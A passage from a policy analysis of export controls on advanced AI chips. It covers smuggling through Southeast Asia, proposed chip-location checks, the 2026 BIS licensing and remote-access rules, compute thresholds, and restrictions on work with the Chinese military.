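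To prove fraud, prosecutors must show that somebody deceived a supplier. That may be impossible if the supplier knew where the servers were going, as prosecutors allege some Supermicro employees did in the American case. Malaysia's permit rule covers that situation because an exporter needs a permit whether or not anyone lied to the manufacturer. But Malaysian officials have to catch the shipment or reconstruct it afterwards, while Singapore can build a fraud case from orders and emails.

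Neither country can easily finish such a case alone. The documents behind the $390 million sale were in Singapore, the servers went to Malaysia and some of the suppliers' records were in the United States. An agreement to exchange evidence quickly could help more here than a promise to adopt the same control list.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The server measures how long this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

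maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Johor gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 300 kilometres away. Dividing by two accounts for the signal's trip there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is not in China, provided nobody has copied its key. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a congested network can delay a signal from a nearby chip. A chip that does not reply may be in China, in storage or broken, and an inspector must visit to find out. Location checks can therefore direct inspectors to the right building but cannot replace them. They also do not show who is using the chip.

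Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some kind of check on chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for controlled chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Commerce could accept a company's own attestation or an inspection of its site instead of a timed signal.

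Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act's "periodic" inspections would let a company prepare for each visit and that its deadlines are too long. The first objection is a good one, but Commerce could fix the problem by ordering surprise visits.

The dispute in Washington has mostly been about feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

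The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of the annual defence bill that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. The bill includes the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers.

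Grunewald and Fist suggested that BIS could use its existing powers to make regular proof of location a condition of a chip licence. This would have had little effect in Malaysia in 2025, when most buyers there did not need a licence, but most have needed one since November 2026.

### Licences for five countries

The rule on remote access that BIS put into effect on 19 November requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The rule also restricts data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power.

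The licence requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary can therefore receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian cloud company must apply for one. The company shipping the chips must report the exempt transactions, according to Morrison Foerster.

The security case for this difference is that U.S. authorities have more power over an American parent company. But the charges against Supermicro staff suggest that American ownership does not guarantee honest employees, although that case concerns a seller and not a data centre operator. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over local ones, which makes it harder for BIS to persuade the five governments that the rule is only about smuggling.

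The rule also threatens governments. BIS says it will monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond in several ways:

- restrict imports from the country
- require new licences for its chips
- move it to a less favourable group under U.S. export rules
- put the people and companies involved on the Entity List, or temporarily ban exports to them

The last of these targets suspected smugglers, while the others would hurt a whole economy. Malaysia, for example, could lose access to chips for data centres whose operators have done nothing wrong. The threat to restrict imports is the most surprising, because it brings trade penalties back into export control after the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind Malaysia's trade agreement.

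In its summary of the rule, BIS does not define tolerating evasion or explain how one of the five countries could get its licence requirement lifted. This leaves BIS free to bargain, but it makes the threat less useful. A government that announces a smuggling ring also provides evidence that smugglers use its territory. If it expects to be punished for that, it has a reason not to look for smuggling. BIS could remove this problem by promising to count reported cases in a country's favour. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

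### The Emirati law of 2007

The United States has made a similar threat before. In February 2007 BIS asked for public comment on a new Country Group C, for "destinations of diversion concern", whose members would face tighter licensing. It named no countries, but the United Arab Emirates was an obvious candidate because traders in Dubai had long resold American goods to Iran. In 2006 BIS had also restricted exports to Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai company, over electronic parts that could be used in roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

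The Emirates adopted its first general export control law that August. BIS never put a country in Group C. The timing suggests the threat worked, but the Emirates had other reasons to act. Since 2004 the United Nations Security Council had required every country to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction, and in December 2006 it had banned supplies for Iran's nuclear and missile programmes.

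Enforcing the law also proved harder than passing it. The Emirates did not set up the committee that runs the system until 2009. Dubai traders kept supplying Iran, and after 2022 the Emirates became one of the main routes for Western chips to Russia.

The clear remedy for the 2007 threat was for the Emirates to pass an export control law, which they lacked. Malaysia has had such a law since 2010 and Singapore since 2002. Both can tighten their laws, but they mostly need to know which companies hold the chips and to have enough people to check.

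### Pressure and shared information

Pressure has a better record than shared information of getting governments to adopt rules. The Emirati law and Malaysia's permit requirement both followed an American threat, though neither government acted for that reason alone. Shared information has done more to find particular companies and chips. Nvidia's records preceded the inspection of Megaspeed, and a published list of seven names let Malaysia act within about a week. For more than a year before that, Malaysia's permit rule had not given it a list of importers.

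Giving the five countries in the November rule customer records and serial numbers would probably achieve more than threatening them again. Pressure would still matter if a government received this information and did nothing, and BIS could then judge much more fairly which governments were tolerating evasion.

But Washington also has to act on what it knows. By June 2025 it had Singapore's help, had asked for Nvidia's sales records and had interviewed Megaspeed's founder, yet BIS did not restrict Megaspeed until November 2026. Investigators may have wanted to protect a criminal case, but for most of that time the United States had not publicly designated Megaspeed as a company that Malaysia's data centres should avoid.

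## Preventing restricted companies from renting computing power abroad

A Chinese company that can rent the chips it wants does not need to smuggle them. An AI developer in Hangzhou can send its data to a data centre in Johor, train a model on the chips there and download it. Because the chips reached Johor legally and stay there, customs records, end-use checks and location signals would show nothing wrong.

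U.S. export law controls exports, reexports and transfers of items. In January 2009 BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was none of these, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The customer gets the machine's output, while the owner keeps the machine and its technology. In AI training, though, the output is the valuable part, because it is a model that the company can download and run in its own country on other chips.

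### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over the rental of computing power. The vote was 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that the sponsor, Mike Lawler, moved to suspend the rules, a faster procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

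The approved text of the US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a U.S.-controlled item over a network from a different location. The use counts only if the commerce secretary determines that it could pose a serious risk to U.S. national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licences for such access and penalise people who obtained or provided it without one. Both negligent and deliberate access would count, but prosecutors would have to prove the same criminal intent as now.

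The Act would authorise BIS to extend existing controls to remote access, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains, but BIS would have to write the rules before the Act could stop any rental. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about those rules, including their likely effect on the U.S. economy, but would not need the committees' approval.

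The Act would also cover the rental of chips that stay in the United States, which controls on shipments cannot. When a Chinese company rents a chip in Virginia, the chip has not been exported. The Act would still apply, as long as the user is foreign and in a different place from the chip.

The Senate received the bill on 13 January and referred it to the Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* also dates the last action to 13 January. In July, lawmakers moved to add three other chip measures, the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts, to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Reports found the same three in the final text in December. The Remote Access Security Act was therefore probably still in committee in early December 2026, and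 it will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### How section 744.24 works

BIS issued section 744.24 of the EAR without the new power. The section, in force since 19 November 2026, controls chips going into a data centre according to whom the data centre will serve. It is meant to bring protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

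Suppose a distributor is about to send 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips to a data centre in Osaka that has promised half of them to a customer called Orchid Cloud. Japan is a useful example because it is not one of the five countries where most buyers already need a licence.

The distributor needs a licence if, when it ships the chips, it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company from Macau or a D:5 country. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen, and BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the distributor ignored warning signs or avoided learning the facts. If a firm in Shenzhen pays Orchid's bills, the distributor cannot protect itself by asking no questions. But if it asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies, it probably does not have knowledge.

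Whether Orchid counts as Chinese depends on where it and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters. If the parent is in Hangzhou, Orchid counts as Chinese even if it has an office in Singapore and British directors. The rule also covers indirect access, so an independent Singapore company could not rent the chips and pass the computing power on to Hangzhou. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau, which is a broader check than the headquarters test. A start-up founded in China can move its headquarters to Singapore, as the AI company Manus did in 2025, and may then pass the headquarters test even if its founders and engineers have not changed.

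Computing power is "significant" when it totals more than 12,000,000 TPP. Morrison Foerster expl2ains that this applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. An operator cannot avoid the rule by renting Orchid 200 chips in Osaka and 200 in Tokyo if the two sites work as one. But if Orchid rents 300 chips from each of four unconnected operators, the operators may each stay below the threshold.

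It is less clear whether the rule counts Chinese customers of the same data centre together or separately. Morrison Foerster describe computing power supplied to "companies", while the Wiley alert refers to "an entity". Ten Chinese companies with 50 B200s each would put an operator over the limit if counted together, but not if counted separately. Cloud companies can ask BIS about this in their comments on the rule.

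Suppose the Osaka operator bought its chips for Japanese drug companies and signed up Orchid a year later. The EAR treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item stays in place. The operator would therefore need a licence before giving Orchid more than the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. It would still need one if the chips were in Japanese-made servers, because this control has no minimum share of American content.

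A law about transfers is harder to apply to existing customers. If the operator had served Orchid since 2025, it would not be moving the chips or changing their use. BIS says such a data centre must get a licence within 90 days of the effective date, which is 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters much less to an operator that already has enough American chips than to one that wants to buy more. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, and the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis.

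The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same threat. The exemption spares ordinary business, but it depends on how the chips are used. Some of the largest Chinese users of recommender systems, including ByteDance and Alibaba, also develop advanced AI models and can use the same chips for both. To rely on the exemption honestly, an operator needs some way to tell whether its customer is running a recommender system or developing an advanced AI model.

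Under Section 744.24, BIS will review licence applications case by case, so it could allow Chinese companies to rent large numbers of chips, subject to conditions.

### How many chips reach the threshold

With Nvidia's published speeds, again leaving out the shortcut that skips zeros, the calculation for the H100 is:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758

| Chip | Speed, in trillions of operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
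|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 at 16 bits | About 15,800 | About 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 at 16 bits | 36,000 | About 333 |
| GB300 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 |

The H100 figure is for the version usually found in large AI servers. A slower version that fits a standard expansion slot has a TPP of about 12,100, so about 990 of those reach the limit. The GB300's score is based on 4-bit arithmetic because TPP uses whichever bit length gives the highest result. At 16 bits, its score would be about 40,000. A customer that trains models with 16-bit numbers therefore reaches the limit with less useful computing power if it rents GB300s instead of H100s.

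Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so it takes fewer than three racks to reach the threshold. The abandoned Diffusion Rule had a more generous exception for small orders, which allowed each buyer 26,900,000 TPP a year, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, another Wiley alert.

A customer below the limit can still do substantial AI training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, which has the same TPP as the H100. On 758 chips, that run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. This excludes earlier experiments, and the leading models of 2026 need far more computing power. Because TPP measures speed and not how long chips are used, a company that rents 700 H100s all year stays under the limit, while one that rents 1,000 for a weekend appears to exceed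 it.

### What a partner government would have to add

BIS would have little leverage over an operator in Johor that bought its chips second-hand, borrows from local banks and has no plans to expand. An agreement would therefore have to ask the partner government to regulate such an operator directly.

Few partners have laws to stop restricted companies from renting computing power, because their export controls mainly cover goods and technology that cross a border. A partner could permit companies to run large data centres only if they follow its rules, which would cover every operator, including those with no connection to the United States. Malaysia has already used its project approvals in a similar way, when it told operators to avoid Megaspeed and the other listed companies.

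Such a law would first need to make cloud companies identify their customers. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses. A partner country could require the same, at least for customers that rent more than a few dozen advanced chips.

Operators would then have to find out who owns each customer and record how many chips the customer used and when, since the U.S. threshold is a number of chips rather than a sum of money. Many operators already measure this for billing. Without audits, however, a dishonest operator could keep one set of records for the inspector and another for the customer. An auditor could compare the records with the number of chips on site, the electricity bills and the bank statements.

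The United States has some experience of setting conditions like these for trusted buyers. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security began approving data centres to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The rule in force in August 2026, as published on the regulations site CustomsMobile, required an approved company to meet physical, cyber and personnel security standards and have no ties to military end users. Companies applied for that status because they wanted chips, whereas a national law would also apply to companies that were not seeking anything from the U.S. government.

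#### Privacy and trade secrets

Most of these records concern companies, but they include personal data about directors and staff, so data protection law may limit what a partner can send abroad. Usage records are also commercially sensitive, because a sudden rise in the number of chips a company uses can reveal that it has started to train a new model, which its competitors would like to know. Customers in Europe and Japan might not want U.S. officials to have that information.

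The partner could reduce the problem by keeping the records itself and answering specific questions, such as whether any company with a Chinese parent used more than 333 B200s in March. An operator can answer that without reading a customer's data or code. Checking the exemption for recommender systems would be more intrusive, because the number of chips does not show what program is running. Patterns of memory use and network traffic may help distinguish types of work, but a customer could try to disguise them.

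Legal uncertainty about reporting customers is also a problem in the United States. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, said it would give American companies "the legal clarity they need" to do so, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A partner country that wanted its operators to report suspicious customers would probably have to protect those operators from lawsuits too.

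#### Shell companies

Ownership checks are the weakest part. A company's registered directors may be acting for somebody else, and ownership registers leave out people with smaller stakes. Singapore's generally covers only people with more than 25% of the shares or votes, so four partners with a quarter each may not appear in it. An operator in Osaka cannot investigate a chain of companies through Singapore and the British Virgin Islands the way a police force could.

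The size of these rentals makes them harder to hide. At $2 an hour for each chip, renting 758 H100s costs more than $13 million a year. A new company with no products and two employees should have trouble explaining where it got that much money and what it does with the chips. Operators could refuse or report such customers, and banks already ask similar questions to prevent money laundering. A Chinese company could still hide behind a real business with plausible uses for the chips, and investigators would then need bank records from several countries to expose it.

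### How governments supervised supercomputers

The United States and Japan once supervised the use of individual computers much more closely. In the 1980s their companies made nearly all of the world's supercomputers. Cray led the market in the United States, and Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC competed with it from Japan. U.S. officials worried that foreign buyers would use the machines to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Customers could have avoided purely American security conditions by buying from Japan, so the two governments agreed on common safeguards for supercomputers exported to other countries. They revised the arrangement in 1991.

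In an early and difficult case, India asked for a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors. Officials in Washington feared that Indian scientists would use it for nuclear weapons research, or that its technology would reach the Soviet Union, which supplied much of India's military equipment. In 1987, after long negotiations, the Reagan administration offered the single-processor X-MP/14 instead. India could use it for monsoon forecasting and related agricultural research, but not for weapons work. Cray installed it at a forecasting centre in New Delhi, where security conditions restricted who could use it and company staff helped monitor it.

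U.S. regulations later listed the kinds of condition that officials could attach to such a sale. They included:

- security staff at the site and supervision around the clock
- approval of each user, with control over accounts and passwords
- inspection of programs, and the power to stop one while it was running
- daily checks of the usage logs, which the buyer had to keep for at least a year
- access for U.S. officials to the machine, its software and its logs

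The exporter had to keep representatives at the site or make them readily available to guide the security staff. Officials could therefore monitor what the computer did as well as where it was. Such monitoring was practical because a supercomputer cost millions of dollars, a country might have only one or two, and relatively few people used each one. Even so, inspectors could not always tell a program's purpose from its mathematics, because weather models and nuclear weapons codes both simulate the flow of fluids.

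The regime loosened mainly because fast computers became common. U.S. rules measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP. The threshold for a supercomputer was 195 MTOPS in 1991 and 1,500 in 1994. From January 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as India, China and Russia could receive machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while military buyers there needed a licence for anything above 2,000. By 2002 the threshold for those countries was 190,000. Ordinary processors had improved so much that customers could match an older supercomputer by connecting many of them. Computer makers also argued that strict controls would cost them sales without denying much computing power to anyone.

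In some of the first sales under the looser rules, Russian nuclear weapons laboratories obtained American computers without the necessary licences. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid $8.5 million in fines over one of the sales. Congress had already restored some supervision in late 1997, requiring exporters to give notice before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries and officials to check on the machines after delivery.

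India set up its own supercomputing centre in 1988. In 1991 the centre introduced the PARAM 8000, which combined many commercially available processors. India had a reason to build the machine because Cray's were restricted, and it was able to do so because capable processors had become widely available.

Like those early supercomputers, AI data centres are large and expensive, and their operators already keep logs. But a cloud company may have thousands of customers, and no team of inspectors could read all their programs. The fixed threshold is also likely to become outdated, as the MTOPS limits did. If BIS does not raise it as chips improve, the rule will eventually cover ordinary rentals.

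### Rhodium's two scenarios

BIS could use case-by-case licensing to refuse nearly all large rentals to Chinese companies or to allow many of them under supervision. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how each policy would change the gap in computing power. It defines the gap as the computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power available to Chinese firms.

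In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American AI chips through the large U.S. cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales to China. Both scenarios assume that the United States stops smuggling and unregulated rental. The results for 2030 also depend on how much China increases its own chip production.

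| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised rental through U.S. companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls make the biggest difference if China struggles to make its own chips. In that case, the gap in 2030 is more than three times as large under strict controls as under supervised rental. If Chinese production grows quickly, the gap is still larger under strict controls, but by much less.

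Supporters of rental argue that U.S. policy will affect Chinese chip production. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, and others say tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. A company that rents chips can lose access the day its contract ends, while an owner can keep using them for years. The renter's engineers also continue to write software for Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's. If the company rents from an American cloud provider, U.S. authorities can demand the provider's records without asking another government.

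Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of this argument. If Huang is completely right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and supervised rental keeps it slow, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Supervised rental would therefore at best match strict enforcement on this measure, and it would do worse if Chinese production grew at the same rate under both. The published multiples are round numbers and depend on forecasts of Chinese factories that could easily be wrong.

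The measure counts a rented chip and one made by Huawei as equally available to China, although Washington can cut off only the rented one. If a crisis came in 2030, a five-fold gap would therefore be better for the United States if many of the chips China was using were rented than if they were all Chinese-made.

That advantage depends on China coming to rely on American computing power. Rhodium Group describes the Chinese government as trying to do without American chips in order to become self-reliant, and expects it to continue. Chinese companies could rent American computing power for their most urgent work while the government kept paying for new chip factories. If Washington then ended the rentals, the companies would still have any models they had trained and downloaded.

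Supporters of strict controls, including the American AI company Anthropic, put more weight on the next few years. They think AI may soon be able to develop its own successors with little human help, so a lead in computing power in 2027 could matter more than one in 2030. The gap in 2027 is 12 times under strict enforcement and 7 times under supervised rental. If AI improves more gradually, a temporary lead matters less and the effect on Chinese chipmaking matters more. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a policy between the two, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House will keep the United States from committing to either.

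## Restricting work with the Chinese military

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power covers Chinese companies in general, so a data centre mainly has to find out where its customer is headquartered. The older U.S. rules on military customers depend on what the customer does, which is much harder to find out. An agreement to stop work with the Chinese military would have to cover four activities, which existing law treats very differently.

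| Activity | Main U.S. rule | Nearest allied rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selling goods | Licence for specified goods going to military users in China, and for all U.S.-controlled goods going to Chinese military intelligence | Britain can require a licence for most goods going to the Chinese armed forces |
| Providing computing or technical services | Licence for large rentals to any Chinese company, for help to Chinese military intelligence and for military training | Australia requires a permit for many services related to military goods |
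| Joint research | No general ban; licence for sharing controlled technology, with an exemption for most research meant for publication | Australia has a similar permit and exemption |
| Employing former military or technical staff | Licence for military training; limits on former service members' jobs with certain governments, including China's | Australia requires permission for former defence staff to work for most foreign governments |

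### Who counts as a military customer under U.S. law

Section 744.21 of the EAR requires a licence to send certain goods to a Chinese military end user, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* defines military end users to include the armed forces, the national police and most government intelligence bodies. The definition also covers anyone whose work is intended to support the production, maintenance or operation of military equipment, such as a private company that repairs fighter aircraft.

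Until 2020 the rule covered goods for military uses in China but not goods that a Chinese military body wanted for other purposes. BIS's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls* (2020) extended the rule to those purchases and added more goods to its list. Most goods on the list are less sensitive, such as ordinary electronics. Advanced AI chips already need a licence for any buyer in China.

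The rule on military intelligence is stricter. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires sellers to get a licence before sending China's military intelligence services anything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods such as American-made office chairs.

Both rules are weaker in the countries where smugglers and data centres operate. If a Chinese military supplier opens an office in Malaysia, that office counts as a military end user only if BIS has put it on its list. A seller would still need a licence if it knew the goods were going on to a weapons factory in China, but it could truthfully say its customer was not on the list.

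BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) also requires U.S. persons to get a licence before they support the military intelligence services of China and several other countries. "U.S. persons" covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States. Support includes work that they know may help those services. An American engineer in Dubai would need a licence to maintain a computer system for Chinese military intelligence, even if all its parts came from a Chinese company such as Huawei.

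In December 2022 Congress allowed BIS to extend these limits to work for foreign military, security and intelligence services more generally. In 2024 BIS proposed applying them to U.S. persons' support for military end users and military production, in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*.

### Britain, the European Union and Japan

Under Article 4 of the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, an exporter may need a licence for unlisted goods that are for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Military use here mostly means building the goods into weapons or using them to make, test or maintain weapons, so an army's office computers would not count.

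Article 4's military control may not cover China, even for goods going to weapons factories. The control applies to countries under an arms embargo formally imposed by the EU Council, the United Nations Security Council or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The EU's embargo on China comes from a political declaration that European leaders made in June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, so Article 4, read literally, does not cover China. A member state can still add particular goods to its own control list, as the Netherlands did with chipmaking machines.

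CSIS described allied controls on services as limited to weapons of mass destruction. The EU regulation goes a little further because Article 8 lets officials require a licence for technical help with listed goods that are for military use in an embargoed country. Article 8 uses the same definition of an embargo, so it has the same problem with China.

Britain inherited the EU's rule and changed it in May 2022. It added China to the countries covered and extended the control to goods for use by armed forces, police and security services, with exceptions for medical supplies, food, clothing and other consumer goods. For this wider category, an exporter needs a licence only if the government tells it to get one. This means a small manufacturer doesn't have to investigate every Chinese customer, but the control doesn't cover sales that officials never hear about.

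In October 2025, Japan began requiring exporters to check the use and the user themselves for a set of higher-risk goods. Previously, a Japanese company selling unlisted goods to China generally needed a licence on conventional-weapons grounds only if the trade ministry told it to apply. The ministry can now also demand a licence for a shipment to a friendly country if it suspects that the goods will go elsewhere. This could help limit resale through partner countries, which the older Japanese rules largely did not cover.

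### Joint research

American universities may work with Chinese ones that serve the military, within limits. BIS put the Harbin Institute of Technology, which does extensive defence research, on the Entity List in 2020. An American professor can still write a paper with a colleague there if they intend to publish all the results, but would need a licence to send the institute laboratory equipment or software.

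Britain also requires researchers and postgraduate students from many countries, including China, to get clearance through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme before working on sensitive subjects in Britain. The scheme does not apply if such a researcher stays abroad and works with a British professor by email.

These rules mostly control technology and people crossing borders, but a Chinese military laboratory may learn most from months of discussion with foreign researchers about why an experiment failed. An agreement could require universities to tell their government about projects with listed military institutions before the projects begin. This would be much less intrusive than a general ban on research with China, although a project with an unlisted civilian university could still help the military.

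### The pilots and Australia's 2024 law

Export controls are poorly suited to restricting knowledge a person already has. In October 2022, British officials said that as many as 30 former military pilots had gone to train the Chinese armed forces. They warned others not to work for the Test Flying Academy of South Africa, a private school training large numbers of Chinese pilots.

Days later Australian police arrested Daniel Duggan, a former U.S. Marine Corps pilot who had worked at the school about a decade earlier, according to AFP's *US ex-Marine loses extradition appeal in China pilots case* (2026). U.S. prosecutors had charged Duggan in 2017 with training Chinese military pilots to take off from and land on aircraft carriers. Duggan denies the allegations and says the United States is unfairly singling him out. In April 2026 an Australian judge rejected his appeal against extradition,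 AP (2026) reported.

The U.S. case rests on the ITAR, which treat training a foreign military as a "defense service" that needs a State Department licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Air Force Pilot Arrested for Providing Defense Services* (2026) describes a second prosecution under the same rules. Prosecutors allege that Gerald Brown, a former fighter instructor, went to China in December 2023 to train air force pilots and stayed until February 2026. They say a co-conspirator negotiated his contract with Stephen Su Bin, who had pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to hack American defence contractors. Su's company had been on the Entity List since 2014, but that list restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, not recruitment as such.

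Australia's defence minister ordered a review of the rules for former staff in November 2022. Parliament later passed the *Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets) Act 2024*, which created two offences, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

The first offence covers former members of the permanent armed forces, reservists who have served full-time, and former staff of the Defence Department and the Australian Submarine Agency. They need permission to do any work, paid or unpaid, for a foreign military or government body. A state-controlled company counts as a government body if its ties to the government give it special legal rights or benefits. The second offence covers all other Australian citizens and permanent residents, but only if they train a foreign military or government body in military tactics or in the use of military goods and technology.

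Neither offence applies to work for the United States, Britain, Canada or New Zealand, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets (SAMS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The Act does not single out China, so a former Australian naval officer needs permission to advise the Japanese navy as well as the Chinese one.

The minister must refuse an application if the work would, on a reasonable view, harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. Permission lasts for up to three years. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Authorisation requirements*, the restriction on all work by former staff ends after a period that depends on their old job. The narrower rule on training has no time limit.

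A former submarine technician who wants to repair ferries at a Chinese state shipyard needs permission if the shipyard meets the definition of a government body, even though ferries are civilian. An aircraft mechanic who never worked in defence does not need permission under this Act to service engines abroad, provided the job involves no training. Australia's separate permit rules may still apply if the engines are military.

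The first person charged under the Act had no alleged connection to China. In April 2026 police accused a 25-year-old army reservist of serving without permission as a drone operator in Ukraine's armed forces, according to the Australian Federal Police's *SA Army reservist charged with breaching Defence legislation* (2026). This one prosecution is little evidence that the law has discouraged pilots from going to China, though it may have. In its *SAMS consultation paper*, the Defence Department has since asked for comments on changes to the list of restricted jobs.

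A partner government could copy this approach without declaring China an enemy, because the Act's public list includes only exempt countries. It would have to decide whether to cover civilian experts. Australia's broad restriction would not stop a chip engineer who had never worked in defence from joining a Chinese military laboratory, unless the job involved training covered by the second offence. Taiwan's rules come closer to covering civilian experts, since people who have worked on government-funded core technologies may need approval to travel to mainland China.

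### When a civilian company also supplies the military

China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. Many of these organisations also have civilian customers, so a truthful description of their business may leave out their military work.

A state electronics group, the local government and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin founded the chip designer Phytium in 2014. Phytium sold processors for office computers and servers, and TSMC made chips for it in Taiwan. In April 2021 The Washington Post reported that Phytium processors also ran a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a military-run institute that works on hypersonic missiles. BIS put Phytium on the Entity List the next day, and TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders from it.

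BIS already had reasons to look closely at Phytium, because it had put the aerodynamics centre on the Entity List in 1999 and Phytium's co-founder, the Tianjin supercomputing centre, in 2015. But neither listing automatically covered Phytium. Even after BIS listed the company itself, many chips made abroad remained outside the restrictions until October 2022, when BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Phytium and 27 other listed organisations.

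A Taiwanese official who asked what Phytium's chips were for could have been told, truthfully, that they were used in office computers. The official would have needed to read Chinese research papers, procurement notices and descriptions of supercomputers to find the military customer. Few export control agencies have many people who can do that, so an agreement to share what they find might help more than another promise to stop military sales.

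*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites a June 2026 New York Times report that the Chinese military had sought Nvidia chips for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games. Procurement notices for such chips identify the military buyer, but the reseller that wins the contract is harder to recognise, because to a distributor in Singapore it may look like any other computer company.

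The United States has the same difficulty with chips it allows into China. Its H200 licences require companies to identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. IST argues that these conditions are hard to verify because a buyer can move the chips after import or use a shell company to hide who benefits.

### G42, Huawei and the missile allegation

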